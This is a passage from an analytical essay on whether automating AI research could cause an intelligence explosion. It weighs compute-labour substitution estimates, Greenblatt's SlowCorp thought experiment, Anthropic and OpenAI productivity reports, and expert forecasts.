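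Davidson considers a cap below ten times today's pace implausible. Nobody has tested this, so he bases his view on thinking through what abundant researchers could do and on talking to people in the field. He thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. The two ends of that range give similar results for the first tenfold increase in labour, but differ by a factor of three at a thousandfold increase. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%, which he defines as effective training compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) rising at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware.

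In practice compute isn't fixed. Kwa says it is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's formula speeds up research by a factor of 1.6 a year even if labour contributes nothing more. Some models leave labour out, so they can't show how much automated researchers would add. For example, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make algorithmic progress depend on experiment compute and past progress. They conclude that the length of task AI can do grows in proportion to the growth of compute, so slower growth in compute would slow AI progress too.

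### The slow corporation

No one can yet observe research with thousands of times more labour, so in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask how much a company would lose with much less labour. They imagine three companies with the same total compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
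| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | none above today's median | as today | all world-class |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers are as good as the best human researchers and work 50 times as fast, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year.

Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve very little in its week. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would match it in a tenth of a year at most. He argues that if cutting labour this much makes research at least ten times slower, a similar increase should make it at least ten times faster. His best guess for AutomatedCorp is 20 times faster. Anyone who expects only a small gain from automated research should explain why SlowCorp would do so badly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* similarly argues that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth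 as many researchers as today, or if they worked ten times slower.

The formula behind the labour table gives one possible explanation. At σ = 0.7, a fiftyfold cut in labour makes research 15 times slower, while a fiftyfold increase makes it only 3.4 times faster, so a person can consistently believe that SlowCorp would be severely slowed and that AutomatedCorp would gain little. At σ = 1, the slowdown and the speedup are both sevenfold.

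Greenblatt anticipates this by comparing AI research to a wheat field, which would yield much less with a hundredth of the water but hardly any more with a hundred times as much. He doubts that AI research is at such a point, because the compute it uses has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and is still useful. That growth also left raw compute plentiful relative to researchers, which makes it more likely that extra researchers would help. But the largest training runs have grown too, so researchers may not have more compute than they need for a convincing experiment.

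Greenblatt's other reply asks the reader to imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. To them, a human company would look like AutomatedCorp, and they might wrongly conclude that thinking at human speed wouldn't help much. Greenblatt sees no reason to expect an increase in labour from the human level to matter less than a decrease, unless there is evidence that human labour happens to be near the point where more stops helping.

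A week is also an unnaturally short time for people to work in. SlowCorp's staff would spend much of it getting started, and a company that had always worked under such limits would have automated more and organised itself differently. The thought experiment therefore overstates the loss, and Greenblatt suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks to compensate. But AutomatedCorp could adapt too, so allowing for adaptation doesn't favour only the sceptics.

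### What AI companies report

Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. That share alone doesn't show how much faster anyone worked. Combined with the eightfold rise in output, it would mean that people themselves wrote up to 1.6 times as much code as they did before AI. That seems unlikely, because staff spend much of their time instructing agents. Claude's true share is probably well above 80%, or some of the code counted as human also came from AI.

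In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain at about fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, as METR's trials would suggest. Anthropic reported a much smaller effect on research as a whole. In April 2026, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document describing the model's tests and risks) that the gain was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of progress. A system card from September 2026 still reported no sustained doubling due to AI.

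On Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold gain for researchers would speed up research by a factor of 2.14, more than a doubling. The staff's estimate is therefore consistent with the system cards only if the staff overestimate their gain or the formula gives labour too much weight. Kwa's estimate of a 2.5-fold gain would give a factor of about 1.7. Kwa can't check Anthropic's figure because the company hasn't published its method. The figure also doesn't reassure him much, because a company could stay below a doubling until AI had automated more than 90% of its coding.

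According to the April card, the gain was mainly in engineering rather than research judgment. Anthropic has since reported some progress on judgment. In tests where Claude and human researchers each made a decision about AI research, Claude models released in 2025 did better than the researchers half of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. Better judgment could save compute as well as labour, because a researcher who chooses better experiments needs fewer of them.

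According to Cunningham and colleagues, models from the spring of 2026 generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, such as Anthropic's task of speeding up training code, but often failed at complex debugging. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as showing little or no improvement. If he is right, models can improve quickly at coding and optimisation without becoming much better at the messier parts of research.

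OpenAI's use of compute shows that it finds AI coding help valuable. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research compute running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1% to grow that much, and OpenAI hasn't said how it would otherwise have used the compute. But processor time that a company gives to coding agents is not available for experiments.

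### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Even a large speed-up could be temporary. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or hardware, each improvement in AI has to make the next one come sooner by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues express this as a product of three numbers:

return to research × gain in research effort × gain in capability > 1

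The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms eventually become more efficient when research effort rises by 1%. The gain in research effort is how much more research a company gets done when its AI becomes slightly more capable. The gain in capability is how much more capable the AI becomes when its algorithms improve.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. In the data, a 1% improvement in efficiency appears to raise the score by about 0.065 points. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set the return to research at 1. The product then exceeds 1 only if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%.

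The middle number is the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the February 2025 model that developers used in METR's first trial. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave researchers no clear gain at the start of that period, and accept the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for the end. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point. To reach 15% per point, researchers would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

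At 9%, each round of feedback is smaller than the last. An initial 1% improvement in algorithms would eventually lead to another 0.56%, then another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. At 15%, each round would be as large as the one before.

The 9% figure is probably too high. It is based on a self-reported gain, and it measures researchers' productivity rather than research effort, which also depends on compute. Applying Greenblatt's exponent lowers it to about 5%.

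But the 15% threshold is no more certain. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending on the method, the scale of training and how much of the training process they cover. If research effort triples each year and algorithms improve 2.5-fold, the estimate for the largest scale, the threshold rises to about 18%. If they improve tenfold, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate but still above the 5% one. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold now that companies spend so much on coding agents, which would raise the threshold.

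Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average since February 2025 could therefore understate the recent effect. In a summary for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and that the evidence for any single bottleneck isn't overwhelming.

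Progress could also come in spurts. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. By Amdahl's law, even cutting that process's compute to almost nothing would at most double overall efficiency. AI is likely to help most with parts of training where a computer can check the result quickly, such as making existing code run faster. It may help much less with designing new kinds of model, where testing takes a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect rapid acceleration in coding, mathematics and similar fields before it reaches the messier tasks that make up most of the economy.

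### Where the forecasts part

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. His forecast is about automation, which may or may not greatly accelerate progress, while Greenblatt's factor of 20 and Davidson's 10–40% are forecasts of the acceleration itself.

Others give it lower odds. In August 2025 METR (2025) published a pilot survey of 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, METR asked them how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. Estimates rose to 18%, presumably among the superforecasters, if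 AI could outperform people on month-long research projects. The groups were tiny, and they answered before coding agents had spread through AI companies.

These forecasters can agree that AI will soon write nearly all of the code, but they differ mainly over how far abundant research labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. With a thousand times the labour and the same compute, research would be 32 times as fast at σ = 1 and 4.5 times as fast at σ = 0.7. That difference covers most of the range between forecasts of an explosion and forecasts of a moderate gain. These figures don't account for ideas becoming harder to find.

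Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers. Doubling would reveal very little about σ, because twice the labour makes research 1.38 times as fast at σ = 0.7 and 1.41 times as fast at σ = 1, a difference too small for any manager to judge. Ten times the labour makes research 2.4 times as fast at σ = 0.7 and 3.2 times as fast at σ = 1. Few companies could hire ten times the staff for a trial, but one that used AI researchers could give some teams ten times as many as others.
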